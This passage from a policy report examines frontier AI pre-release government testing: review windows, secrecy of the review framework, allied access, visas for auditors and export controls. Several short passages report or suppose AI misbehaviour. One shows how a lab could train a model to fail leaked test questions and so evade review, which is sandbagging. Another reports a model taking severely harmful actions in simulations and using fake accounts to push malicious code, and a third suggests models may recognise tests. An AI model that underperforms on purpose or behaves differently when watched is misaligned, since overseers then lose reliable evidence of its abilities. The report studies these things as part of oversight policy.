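The lab is free to keep that date, because the order states that it does not authorise any compulsory licence or approval. A slow agency therefore mostly delays its own work, whereas it would hold up the company if the law required a licence, as it does for a new medicine. A lab might still wait for an answer to stay on good terms with the administration.

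The order also provides no new money, relying instead on existing budgets, and leaves unclear which organisations should do technical work such as building the benchmark, according to the Congressional Research Service. The review framework that the agencies finished in August might set the response times that the order lacks, but outsiders could not check this while the framework was unpublished.

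### Sixty-four days of work in a 30-day window

The order of the steps matters. In a hypothetical example, a lab offers an agency a model 30 days before trusted partners are due to receive it. The agency wants help from a British specialist, and its lawyers conclude that this requires an export licence.

| Step | Days needed | Finished on day, if each step waits for the last | Finished on day, if the paperwork is already done |
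|---|---|---|---|
| Agree a contract | 15 | 15 | Before the offer |
| Get an export licence | 30 | 45 | Before the offer |
| Set up accounts and secure computers | 5 | 50 | 5 |
| Test the model | 14 | 64 | 19 |

When each step starts only after the previous one ends, the trusted partners receive the model on day 30, while the agency is halfway through its wait for the licence. Testing begins on day 50 and takes only 14 of the 64 days, so even if the testers worked twice as fast, the agency would finish on day 57.

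Applying for the licence while the lawyers negotiate the contract saves 15 days, but the total of 49 days still misses the 30-day deadline. Doing without the British specialist removes the need for a licence and cuts the total to 34 days, which is four days late. The agency meets the deadline comfortably only if it has dealt with both the contract and the licence before the lab makes its offer. It then finishes on day 19 and has 11 days to check the results, brief other agencies and talk to the lab.

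Even 11 days may not be enough if testing reveals a serious problem. If the lab needs two weeks to strengthen its safeguards, it will finish on day 33 and have to postpone the release by three days.

Contracts are the easier part to prepare. CAISI's May agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI cover testing before and after a model's release, and NIST says it drafted them with the flexibility to respond quickly. A licence may be harder to get in advance if the application has to describe a model that the lab has not finished. An agency also needs to have testers free, since a signed contract is not enough to start testing.

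### The cut from 90 days to 30

An earlier draft of the order allowed the government up to 90 days. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). BGR, a lobbying firm, adds that some in the industry wanted only 14 days. Its managing director, Sean Cooksey, called the final version "a minor win for the tech industry", since little else of substance had changed.

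The companies had a commercial reason to want a shorter window, because a lab that waits 90 days loses sales and gives competitors outside the scheme time to catch up. Labs also fear that a voluntary review will later become compulsory, which would make the number of days in the order matter much more. That fear has some basis, since Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that an early draft would have made review mandatory.

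There are also public-interest reasons for the cut. Hospitals and banks are meant to use these models to find weaknesses in their own systems before attackers do, and they cannot start until the government's review ends. A 90-day review could leave them exposed for 60 days longer than a 30-day one, particularly if attackers already have a comparable model. The lab would probably also keep changing the model during the review, so the first month's results could be out of date by the end. Because the scheme is voluntary, the government might learn more from 30 days with every leading lab's model than from 90 days with one.

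The best argument against the cut is that it may leave too little time to test for dangers nobody has tested for before. Charnock and colleagues warned that three weeks is usually too short to design new tests. An agency that saw a strange result on day 19 of a 30-day window would have 11 days left to design a new experiment, compared with about ten weeks in a 90-day window. The order also allows "up to" 30 days, so a lab could offer ten and still take part.

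In the illustrative timeline, an unprepared agency needs 64 days. A 90-day window would have given it enough time, but mostly by making labs and hospitals wait for its paperwork. Thirty days is enough for a prepared agency running familiar tests, which needs 19. The 14 days some companies wanted would be too short even for that agency. A better compromise might have been a normal limit of 30 days, with an extension when the testers can point to a specific result they need to investigate.

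### What slow procedures protect

Labs benefit from some of the procedures that slow agencies down. A federal employee who reveals a company's trade secrets without permission can go to prison. The Congressional Research Service warns that collecting sensitive details of models in federal systems could attract hackers. If an agency skipped its security checks to save a week and then lost a model, labs would have good reason to refuse the next request.

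Procedure also makes it harder for officials to favour some companies over others. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, worries that the government could use its role in choosing trusted partners against companies in conflict with the administration. Anthropic was already suing over the Defense Department's decision to label it a supply chain risk. Written criteria and a record of each decision would give a company some protection, but both take time to produce.

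The rules for hiring and purchasing exist for similar reasons. Agencies must generally advertise vacancies and apply common eligibility standards, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Hiring Process for Positions in the Competitive Civil Service*. These requirements make it harder for managers to give public jobs to their friends. Competition for contracts likewise helps stop an agency from overpaying a favoured supplier, which matters more when the agency's whole budget is $10 million.

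Most of these protections do not depend on when the checks happen. In the 19-day version of the timeline, lawyers negotiate the same contract and officials examine the same licence application as in the 64-day version, only earlier. UK AISI has applied this idea to recruitment by piloting "Class Approvals", which Wallich says speed up hiring while keeping the usual standards for interviews and oversight.

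In other cases an agency has to choose between speed and fairness. Wallich says that name-blind recruitment, which hides applicants' identities from the hiring panel, can make it harder to spot talent in a narrow field. A panel that knew an applicant had written a leading paper on AI deception could decide faster, but it might also favour people it already knew.

Deadlines for government answers would help without removing any checks. The US drug regulator has had target review times since 1992, when Congress let it charge companies fees to pay for more reviewers. Fees from AI labs would give a testing centre some of the same conflicts of interest as a private auditor, so public money would be safer. Deadlines could still lead to hurried decisions if there are too few reviewers.

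## What governments do not pass on

Even if government testers finish in time and confirm that a model is dangerous, the people who could use the finding may never hear of it. Officials can classify the finding, which restricts it to people who hold a security clearance and need it for their work. The testers' agreement with the lab may bar them from sharing what they learned. A senior official can also tell them to stop publishing.

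### The pause in public reports

In June 2026 Trump administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies put Executive Order 14409 into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* names the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, as one of the officials responsible. The article summarises a Wall Street Journal story based on unnamed sources. CAISI was expected to keep testing models and working with other agencies.

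The agencies finished designing the order's review scheme in August, the same month that members of Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing. But in November the Associated Press still described the centre as having stopped. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the centre, according to ABC News.

Exceptions to the pause include the assessments of the Chinese models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. The public seems to have lost the most information about American models, which are the ones CAISI can test before release.

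The Associated Press contrasts this with car safety, where federal researchers crash cars into walls and share the data with the public. A hospital choosing between two AI models has no such government data on how easily each can be misused. Auditors also miss out on testing methods. If CAISI found a way to draw out an ability that a model had hidden, an auditor testing the lab's next model would have to rediscover the method, probably with less time.

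### A framework that only some labs have read

On 4 August White House staff showed the finished review framework to a group of technology companies. The White House did not plan to publish it, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*. The order made the cyber tests classified, but it did not require or prohibit publishing the wider framework.

Outsiders know about the framework mostly through anonymous sources. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, Nolan (2026) reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks. One person familiar with the briefing said that officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". Labs would hand over models nearly ready to launch, and officials from several parts of the administration would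 review them.

Smaller labs must decide whether to join a scheme whose terms they cannot read. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports industry worries that some companies will stay out of the scheme because they were left out of the briefing. The framework also appears to exclude developers of open-weight models. That spares them a review, but some fear that customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved".

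Companies that want early access to a model as trusted partners know little about how officials choose partners. In June OpenAI executives said they had sent the government a list of proposed customers for GPT-5.6 and received feedback, but they could not share details of how the White House made its decisions, according to WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* reports that a White House official later told CNBC that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases". But CNBC's sources said the labs' partner lists would need explicit government approval. Axios could not establish whether allied governments might qualify as partners.

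Shortly before the August meeting, five Democratic senators also wrote to the White House to ask for its criteria for evaluating models, according to *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026). They wanted clear rules instead of instructions that kept changing.

In September more than two dozen organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the letter, and the signatories included Public Citizen, a consumer group, and the conservative-leaning Americans for Prosperity. The groups wanted the administration to involve Congress, and argued that secrecy could entrench the most powerful labs and "likely lead to a loss of public trust", according to Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*. The nonprofit Protect Democracy had already sued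 for the framework and the legal reasoning behind it under the Freedom of Information Act.

These groups want different things from AI policy. Americans for Responsible Innovation favours enforceable federal rules, while Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, another signatory, told Nolan he feared a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Neither can tell from outside whether the framework is too weak or too strict.

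### How much secrecy the tests need

The White House declined to explain its decision to Axios, but there is a reasonable case for keeping parts of the process secret, partly because test questions lose their value once labs know them. Suppose a model can solve 40% of hacking tasks, and the government reviews any model that scores above 30% on a test of 100 tasks. If 50 tasks leak, a lab that wants to avoid review could train its model to fail them. It would still solve about 20 of the other 50, so it would score 20% and escape review, though its real abilities would be unchanged.

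Findings can also help attackers. For example, a report on which hospital systems a model can break into is dangerous until the hospitals have fixed those systems.

These are good reasons to protect the questions and the methods of attack. They don't justify hiding how many days the NSA has to answer a lab, because that number would be useless to a hacker. Secrecy also does little to stop labs from gaming the framework, because the companies with the most advanced models were the ones invited to read it.

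A government can publish results without publishing its method, as UK AISI has done. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported a marked improvement in simulated attacks, although Anthropic had restricted access to the model. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the institute's 32-step attack on a simulated network, which it did in three of ten attempts. That result is consistent with a true success rate between about 7% and 65%, so it shows that the model can complete the attack but not how reliably.

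Even a summary might help a criminal choose which model to use, or draw attention to a weakness before the lab has fixed it. Delaying publication would avoid much of this risk. Security researchers who find a flaw in ordinary software often give the company 90 days to fix it before they publish, and testers could give AI labs a similar period.

The table applies this reasoning to each part of the process.

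| Material | Harm from full publication | What officials could safely publish |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions | Labs could train models to pass or fail them | Subjects covered, and a few retired questions |
| Score that triggers a review | A lab could aim just below it | A description of the abilities that matter |
| Steps and deadlines | Little or none | All of them |
| Criteria for trusted partners | Little, if they name no companies | All of them |
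| Test results | Attackers could learn of unfixed weaknesses | Success rates and number of attempts, after a delay |
| Ways around safeguards | Attackers could copy them | The type of weakness, once the lab has fixed it |

The Federation of American Scientists wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners based on the functions they perform. Nobody outside the responsible agencies now sees the classified tests. For these, the federation proposes outside assessors from federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure facilities and do not depend on AI labs for money. The assessors could catch a badly designed test without making its questions public. They would add some time to the review, and they would not be fully independent, because the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would designate them.

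### The model that Britain did not get to test

Governments that keep information secret at home can still share it with allies. The American and British institutes once worked closely together. In 2024 they jointly tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release and published their findings in NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*.

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without first giving it to UK AISI. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the Financial Times reported that comparable American organisations did get access, and that no lab had previously withheld a major model from the institute before launch.

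Anthropic gave no public explanation at the time and did not respond to IT Pro's questions for *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. A Cabinet Office spokesperson told the publication that UK AISI "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic", and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release the previous week. The spokesperson did not say why Anthropic had withheld its model. Some British officials' private interpretation was that the company was falling into line with the Trump administration.

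The restrictions on Mythos 5.1 do not fully explain why Anthropic kept it from UK pre-release testing either. Only selected American organisations could use the model, but Ticong (2026) points out in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that the same had been true of Mythos 5, and UK AISI still tested it.

On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to keep their new models from UK AISI until American authorities had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) quotes a senior US official who told Politico that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". The remark does not establish that officials made such a request about Mythos 5.1, or that Anthropic acted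 on one. The British test of GPT-6 Astra does not disprove the official's account either, since the Americans may have finished with that model first.

The stated aim was to make American systems secure before sharing the models with partners, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters story. Each new group with access creates another chance of a leak, but testing in sequence uses up the time before release. Suppose each institute needs 19 days, like the well-prepared agency in the earlier example, and the lab allows 30 days for testing. If the British wait for the Americans, they finish on day 38, eight days late. If they start together, both finish on day 19 and can compare results.

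According to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), the Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed its request, so American labs could again give UK AISI early access to their models without going against the administration's wishes. The reversal allows labs to share their models but does not require them to.

Anthropic and UK AISI continued to study the company's models. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that by late October both had found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive model they had tested, but they disagreed about why newer models behaved better. Better training could explain the improvement, or the models could have recognised that they were being tested. Anthropic had earlier reported severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulation runs with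 Mythos 5.1, down from roughly 80% with Mythos 5. A second tester with early access could have examined both explanations before the launch.

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called the episode a "worrying precedent". Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute expects more such refusals, because Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, has also had to wait. It began testing Mythos 5 in September after months of talks, but did not have Mythos 5.1.

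### What the international network shares

The United States and Britain also belong to a network of institutes from nine countries and the EU. It began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the network's July meeting in Seoul, where members demonstrated testing tools and discussed the difficulties of evaluating AI agents. The network also completed its first shared guidance on good practice.

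These exchanges are mostly about methods. Institutes that run a test the same way can compare their results, and smaller institutes can avoid building their own tools. But Kenya's institute cannot test a model that no lab will give it. To learn about the model, it needs an agreement with the lab or another government that is willing and legally able to share its findings.

Two institutes can agree to cooperate more closely. UK AISI reports that it announced an agreement with its Australian counterpart in May 2026, and that the British and German governments issued a joint statement on AI safety in June. Such agreements may make it easier to share confidential findings, but a lab's terms for access to its model can still prevent the institutes from sharing them.

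### What labs get in return

Labs have a practical reason to work with government testers who share their findings. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) credits governments with unusual expertise in national security fields such as cybersecurity. Anthropic gave CAISI and UK AISI access to its systems at several stages of development and changed its defences in response to their findings.

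Labs have less reason to take part in government testing if officials do not share what they find. Suppose testing costs a lab $2 million in staff time and delay, and testers find a serious flaw in 30% of models. If a warning before release is worth $10 million to the lab, the expected benefit of testing is $3 million, or $1 million after costs. If officials classify half of the findings and cannot share them with the lab, the expected benefit falls to $1.5 million and the lab loses $500,000 by taking part. With these invented figures, officials would have to share at least two thirds of their findings for the lab to recover its costs.

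The pause in CAISI's public reports keeps other labs from learning about a flaw in a tested model that their own models might share. It also takes away a reward for good results, since a lab that does well cannot point to a published government assessment. The pause does not by itself stop the centre from briefing the lab whose model it tested.

For a lab that expects bad results, however, the pause makes testing more attractive, because its customers will not read about the results. American labs also have reasons to cooperate besides feedback. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, said companies have little room to refuse once the White House considers a model a national security risk. The administration had already used export controls against two of Anthropic's models in June.

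UK AISI has no comparable power over American companies, so it depends more on giving them something useful. AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* lists helping labs strengthen their security as one of this work's two purposes, alongside informing governments. But AISI's testers cannot help before a launch if they receive the model only afterwards.

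## Visa rules for foreign researchers and auditors

Some safety information is available only in person at the lab. Immigration law therefore affects who can join an audit team, work in a lab's offices, take up a fellowship or attend a closed meeting about unpublished findings. METR had three investigators at OpenAI's offices after the Hugging Face break-in. If a visa delay had kept one of them away, the team would have lost a third of its people and missed anything that only that person would have noticed.

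A visa only gets a specialist into the country. Other laws limit what foreign nationals may see once they arrive.

### The main routes into the United States

The H-1B is the main American visa for skilled workers. Congress caps it at 65,000 approvals a year for most private employers, plus 20,000 for people with advanced degrees, according to Judge Leo Sorokin's *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). Universities and non-profit research organisations are exempt from the cap. The table compares the H-1B with the other routes, using approximate fees that exclude the cost of lawyers and faster processing.

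| Route | Who qualifies | Government fees | Waiting time | Can a small non-profit auditor use it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H-1B | People in specialist jobs that need at least a relevant bachelor's degree | $960–$7,595 | Lottery in March for an October start; exempt employers can apply at any time | Yes, if it counts as a research organisation; otherwise only through the lottery |
| O-1 | People with "extraordinary ability", shown by awards, publications or similar evidence | $500–$1,700 | Weeks to gather evidence, then about three weeks for a fast decision | Yes, mainly for well-known experts |
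| J-1 | Researchers and trainees on an approved exchange programme | $400, plus the sponsor's charges | Several weeks | Usually only through a university or another approved sponsor |
| Student work permission | Foreign students at American universities and recent graduates | A few hundred dollars after graduation | Up to a few months | Yes, for people who studied in the United States |
| Business visit | People attending meetings, conferences or consultations | $40 without a visa, $185 with one | Days without a visa, weeks or months with one | Yes, but the visitor cannot take a job |

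A non-profit auditor that qualifies for the H-1B exemption can skip the lottery and file a petition when it needs to hire someone. To qualify, it must have charitable status, and research must be a fundamental part of its work. METR would have a plausible case because it publishes research. A non-profit that mainly checked companies' paperwork would have a weaker one, and a commercial audit firm would normally have to enter the lottery.

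The O-1 visa has no annual cap, but it suits people with long records better than young specialists. Someone who invented a good test for deceptive models last year may have few awards or publications.

### A British evaluator with six weeks to spare

Suppose a non-profit auditor in San Francisco will get access to a new model in 42 days and wants to hire an evaluator in London who is unusually good at finding backdoors. The auditor pays nearly $3,000 extra to get a decision on a work visa in 15 business days, or 21 calendar days. The evaluator then needs another 14 days for an embassy interview and the return of their passport. The 14-day figure is invented, and real times vary.

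| Route | Preparation | Decision on the petition | Embassy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H-1B, exempt from the cap | 14 days | 21 days | 14 days | 49 days |
| O-1 | 28 days | 21 days | 14 days | 63 days |
| J-1, through a university partner | 21 days | None needed | 14 days | 35 days |
| Business visit without a visa | 1 day | 3 days | None needed | 4 days |

The H-1B arrives a week late and the O-1 three weeks late. A commercial auditor that is not exempt from the H-1B lottery would wait far longer. If it needed the evaluator in November, it would have to enter the lottery the next March, and even if it won, the evaluator could not start until that October.

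In principle, an auditor can use a J-1 visa, but only if they already have a university partner that can treat the audit as part of its own research programme. Finding a partner could easily take up the seven spare days.

A business visit is quick to arrange for British citizens, who can usually travel after getting an online authorisation. A British evaluator could meet the lab's staff and discuss findings, but could not join the auditor's payroll. An evaluator who kept a job with a British organisation might be able to do more. However, the line between consulting with a lab and working there is unclear, and a border officer who thought the evaluator had come to work could refuse entry. An Indian evaluator with the same skills would need a visitor visa and might wait months for an interview.

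Preparation helps here, as it did for the government agency with 64 days of work. If the auditor had gathered the O-1 evidence in advance, the evaluator would arrive on day 35. But if the embassy took 30 days instead of 14, the evaluator would arrive on day 51 and still miss the deadline.

### Two six-figure fees

In September 2025 President Trump issued a proclamation requiring employers to pay $100,000 with certain new H-1B petitions. The government applied it mainly to recruits outside the United States, such as an evaluator in London. Twenty states sued, and on 8 June 2026 Judge Sorokin vacated the policies that agencies had adopted to collect the money. The judge found that the payment worked like a tax that Congress had not authorised, and that the agencies had skipped required procedures.

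The government appealed. On 24 July 2026, three judges of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the First Circuit refused to restore the payment while the case continues (*Order of Court*, 2026). They thought the government had not shown that it was likely to win, partly because Congress usually says so explicitly when it wants officials to charge immigration fees. The order did not decide the appeal. A judge in Washington, D.C. had upheld the payment in December 2025, and that case is also on appeal, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins.

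Trump extended the proclamation for another year on 18 September (Reuters, *Trump extends push for US$100,000 H-1B visas by another year*, 2026). The extension did not overturn the court orders, which still blocked collection of the fee in late October, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Trump's immigration policy is so harmful to talent that Anthropic mentioned it* (2026).

The Department of Homeland Security's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026) proposes a separate fee, under a different law, of $103,265 for every petition subject to the annual cap. The department reached this figure by dividing about $8.78 billion in costs by 85,000 petitions. Employers would pay for much more than the processing of their own petitions, since about a third of the money would go to the immigration courts, according to figures in EIG Law's *DHS Proposes $103,265 Fee for H-1B Cap-Subject Petitions*.

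The two charges would affect auditors differently. The American Institute of Physics points out that the proposed fee exempts non-profit research organisations, while the earlier payment had no general exemption for them.

| Who is hiring | Blocked payment | Proposed fee | Total if both applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt non-profit, recruit in London | $100,000 | None | $100,000 |
| Commercial auditor, recruit in London | $100,000 | $103,265 | $203,265 |
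| Commercial auditor, recent graduate already in the US | Usually none | $103,265 | $103,265 |

On Brundage and colleagues' estimates, bringing in one evaluator from London could cost a commercial auditor a third to two thirds as much as an entire limited (AAL-1) audit. The same charge would be negligible for Anthropic, which had revenue of $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026. High fees could therefore make hiring foreign experts easier for labs than for the auditors who check their work. According to EIG Law, the department estimates that about 76% of the small organisations that file capped petitions would feel a significant economic effect.

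Neither charge applied to the London evaluator's petition in late 2026. But the department has said it will collect the $100,000 if a higher court lifts the order against it, so an auditor planning next year's team cannot be sure what a foreign recruit will cost.

### Students and people who lose their jobs

Many foreign specialists reach audit teams through American universities. Students can intern through Curricular Practical Training (CPT), and graduates can work for one to three years through Optional Practical Training (OPT). *Closing America’s Front Door* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that more college-educated professionals enter the American workforce each year through OPT than through any other work visa programme.

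In October the Department of Homeland Security proposed charging universities $70,000 the first time they recommend a student for OPT and $30,000 for each later recommendation. A science graduate who used all three years would typically cost the university $100,000. O'Brien, of the Institute for Progress, which campaigns for skilled immigration, expects fees of this size to "essentially destroy" the programme. Still, few universities seem likely to pay $100,000 so that a graduate can work for another employer. According to Alonso (2026), in *Trump Proposes $70K Fee for Foreign Student Work Program*, the department argues that reducing fraud outweighs the harm to employers and universities.

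A non-profit auditor could therefore avoid the proposed H-1B fee and still lose its junior recruits. Internships may also become harder to arrange, because Nixon Peabody's *DHS signals heightened scrutiny of CPT programs* (2026) advises universities to check that each internship is integral to the student's course.

Students have avoided a new limit on their stays for now. In November, a federal judge struck down a government rule that would have required most student and exchange visitors to get an extension to stay longer than a fixed period of up to four years (Rahman, 2026, *Judge Strikes Down Trump’s New Visa Limit on Foreign Students*). The rule could have forced a doctoral student partway through a long study of AI deception to ask officials for permission to finish it.

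Foreign workers who lose their jobs currently have up to 60 days to find a new sponsor, change status or leave. In September the government proposed abolishing this grace period for H-1B and O-1 workers, among others, according to the immigration law firm Fragomen. The comment period ended in November, and the proposal was not in force in late 2026. The change could discourage foreign staff at labs from sharing bad news. Any engineer who reports a hidden safety problem to the board risks losing a job and an income, but under the proposal a foreign engineer could also immediately lose the right to stay in the country.

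### Fear of political retaliation

On 26 October Anthropic warned prospective investors in a securities filing that its public positions on AI could lead to "targeted immigration or visa actions affecting our personnel" (Rahman, 2026, *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump*). Anthropic did not report that officials had taken any such action, and companies list many possible risks in these filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. Still, the government had already labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute over military uses of its models, so the company had some reason to expect further retaliation.

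Anthropic also warned that changes in immigration policy could make it harder to recruit. The government approved 219 H-1B workers for the company between the 2021 and 2026 fiscal years. Even if officials took no action against these workers, managers who feared for their colleagues' visas might tone down a report that embarrassed the administration, and outsiders would not know.

The State Department checks the online presence of every H-1B applicant and tells applicants to make their social media profiles public. It says it does this to identify security threats and other people it should not admit. Even so, a foreign auditor who has criticised American AI policy online might decide not to apply.

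In December 2025 the State Department barred five Europeans from entering the United States, accusing them of pushing American platforms to censor speech. They included Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner, and Imran Ahmed, who runs the Center for Countering Digital Hate. Ahmed's group has also tested whether chatbots give teenagers dangerous advice. Auditors who check how well a model blocks harmful content do similar work, and officials could object to it for similar reasons. None of the five was known for testing whether models can hack computers or help make weapons, so their cases do not show that the policy has reached auditors who do that.

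### Britain and the EU

Britain's Global Talent visa requires no employer and is open to foreign specialists whom an approved body endorses as leaders or potential leaders in their field. The Skilled Worker visa requires a job with a licensed sponsor. Applicants abroad can usually expect a decision on either visa within about three weeks.

Whether an American evaluator could get to London within six weeks would depend mostly on whether the auditing organisation already had a sponsor licence. If it did, and the paperwork took a week, the visa might take 28 days. Getting a licence first might add eight weeks, which would miss the deadline. British visitor rules are also more helpful than American ones, because they explicitly let overseas researchers do some research during a visit.

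Most EU countries offer a permit for researchers with a hosting agreement from a research organisation. Officials can take up to 90 days to decide, or 60 if they have already approved the host, so the permit may be too slow for a pre-release test. It is more useful for longer projects, since the holder can do research in other participating countries for limited periods. A small auditor that does not count as a research organisation would have to use another work permit, and the rules for those vary by country.

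Britain's visa routes help UK AISI recruit, but they do not allow its testers to work on site at labs in California. Most leading labs have their headquarters in the United States, so US visa rules have a disproportionate effect on who can audit them in person.

### Restriction or vetting

The proclamation justified the $100,000 payment by arguing that employers use H-1B workers to replace Americans and hold down wages. The Center for Immigration Studies, which favours lower immigration, makes a related case against student work permission (OPT). Its *DHS’s Crackdown on OPT Fraud Will Not Fix the Program’s Biggest Problems* points out that Congress set no cap on OPT and that employers generally pay no Social Security or Medicare taxes on participants' wages, which makes them cheaper to hire than Americans. These arguments have some force for ordinary programming jobs but are weaker for AI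 auditing, where employers struggle to find qualified people of any nationality.

Security is a better reason to restrict access to labs. An auditor who visits three companies may learn secrets from all of them, which makes the auditor a more valuable target for a foreign intelligence service than an employee of one. A hostile government could also threaten an auditor's relatives who still live under its control.

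Some people who want stricter AI safeguards also want tighter visa rules. Humans First, a conservative-led group that advocates stronger guardrails, published an "America First AI Policy" platform in October 2026 that combines export controls with visa restrictions (Gold, 2026, *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions*). Tighter visa rules can conflict with stricter safeguards, because a restriction that kept spies out of labs might also keep out people who could find dangerous flaws. An exemption for vetted auditors could reduce the conflict.

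Khawam and Schnabel (2026) argue in *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* that labs can protect national security by vetting staff according to risk and still recruit the world's best researchers. Partnership on AI, a non-profit of companies, academics and campaigners, also wants governments to base security refusals on specific and credible threats instead of nationality. It adds that immigration restrictions are a poor way to protect information. They do nothing, for example, about a citizen who sells secrets or a hacker who never enters the country.

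To illustrate what each approach gives up, suppose 1,000 foreign specialists apply for sensitive work and two of them are spies. Suppose also that vetting catches 80% of spies and wrongly rejects 5% of honest applicants.

| | Honest specialists turned away | Spies admitted, on average |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 0 | 2 |
| Vetting | About 50 | 0.4 |
| Excluding all foreign applicants | 998 | 0 |

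Vetting keeps about 948 honest specialists but still occasionally lets in a spy. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much damage one spy can do. It might be too risky if every auditor could copy a model's weights, but reasonable if auditors could only send tests to a model on the lab's servers. A lab could require light checks for ordinary testing and much stricter ones for access to a model's internals.

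If vetting added four weeks to the British evaluator's case, even the J-1 would miss the deadline. To avoid this delay, auditors would have to have people vetted before they had a particular job for them, and labs would have to accept one another's vetting results.

### What research on immigration can show about audits

There is good evidence that skilled immigrants contribute a great deal to American research. O'Brien reports that more than 40% of people with science and engineering doctorates in the United States were born abroad. By one leading estimate, high-skilled immigrants accounted for a third of American innovation between 1990 and 2016. More than half of that contribution came from making their American-born colleagues more productive, which suggests that expertise spreads when people work together.

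These studies do not count the AI audits that visa problems delayed or the flaws that an absent evaluator would have found, so "a third of innovation" cannot be read as a third of audit findings. The innovation statistic also averages over thousands of people, while an audit may depend on one. A foreign evaluator's absence may make almost no difference if two American colleagues know the same technique, but if nobody else on the team knows it, the audit could miss flaws that the technique would have revealed.

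A better study would survey auditors on how often they changed a team, shortened a visit or dropped a test because of visa problems. It would also need to separate visa problems from other causes, since a week of access to a lab may be too short even for an evaluator who needs no visa.

### How far remote work removes the barrier

The British evaluator can do much of the job from London without a visa. Black-box testing needs only a connection to the model, and deeper testing can also work remotely while the weights stay on the lab's servers. Interviews can happen by video. American export rules may still apply to what crosses the border.

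The time difference slows remote evaluations. London is normally eight hours ahead of San Francisco, so a nine-to-five day in London ends as San Francisco's begins. If a test fails and the evaluator has to ask the lab why, the answer may not arrive until the next day. In the week of access that some evaluators have had, that allows about five exchanges, which two people in the same office could have in a morning. The evaluator could work evenings, or the lab could assign someone in Europe to answer questions. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and OpenAI and Anthropic have offices there, so a lab could also let the evaluator use a secure room in Britain.

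Remote work helps least with material that a lab refuses to let out of its headquarters, which may include incident records, unreleased research and the most sensitive parts of a model. A remote evaluator also misses the casual conversation in which an engineer mentions a strange result that nobody has written down. Speakers at a closed meeting may say less if they know someone is listening by video.

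When a visa will not arrive in time, the audit team's best option is probably to split the work. American colleagues would work at the lab and send the British evaluator the results they are allowed to share for analysis. But the colleagues might not recognise which results to send, which is why the auditor wanted the British evaluator at the lab.

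## Export controls, citizenship rules and security clearances

A foreign evaluator who gets a visa and reaches the lab in time may still have no right to see the evidence. American export law restricts who may see certain technical information, including some that safety tests produce. Separate rules bar nearly all foreign citizens from seeing classified results.

### The two export regimes

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover "dual-use" items, those with both civilian and military uses, from advanced computer chips to dangerous pathogens. The State Department runs the stricter International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover military items such as fighter jets and missiles, along with biological agents designed or modified for military purposes.

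Both regimes also control information, roughly what someone would need to know to develop, produce or use a controlled item. The EAR term for this is "technology" and the ITAR term is "technical data".

Under the deemed export rule, a conversation in a San Francisco office can count as an export to a foreign colleague's country. The rule does not apply to green card holders, refugees or people granted asylum, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs*.

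Boston College's *Key Definitions*, a guide to export terms, explains that the EAR go by a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency, while the ITAR count every citizenship the person has ever held. An evaluator who was born in Iran and became British is British under the EAR, but under the ITAR, showing them a file is also an export to Iran, which the State Department would almost certainly refuse.

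British and EU export law has no rule as broad as the American one and mainly controls information that leaves the territory. But American controls can still apply to information once it is abroad, so moving an audit to London does not necessarily avoid them.

### One test result and three evaluators

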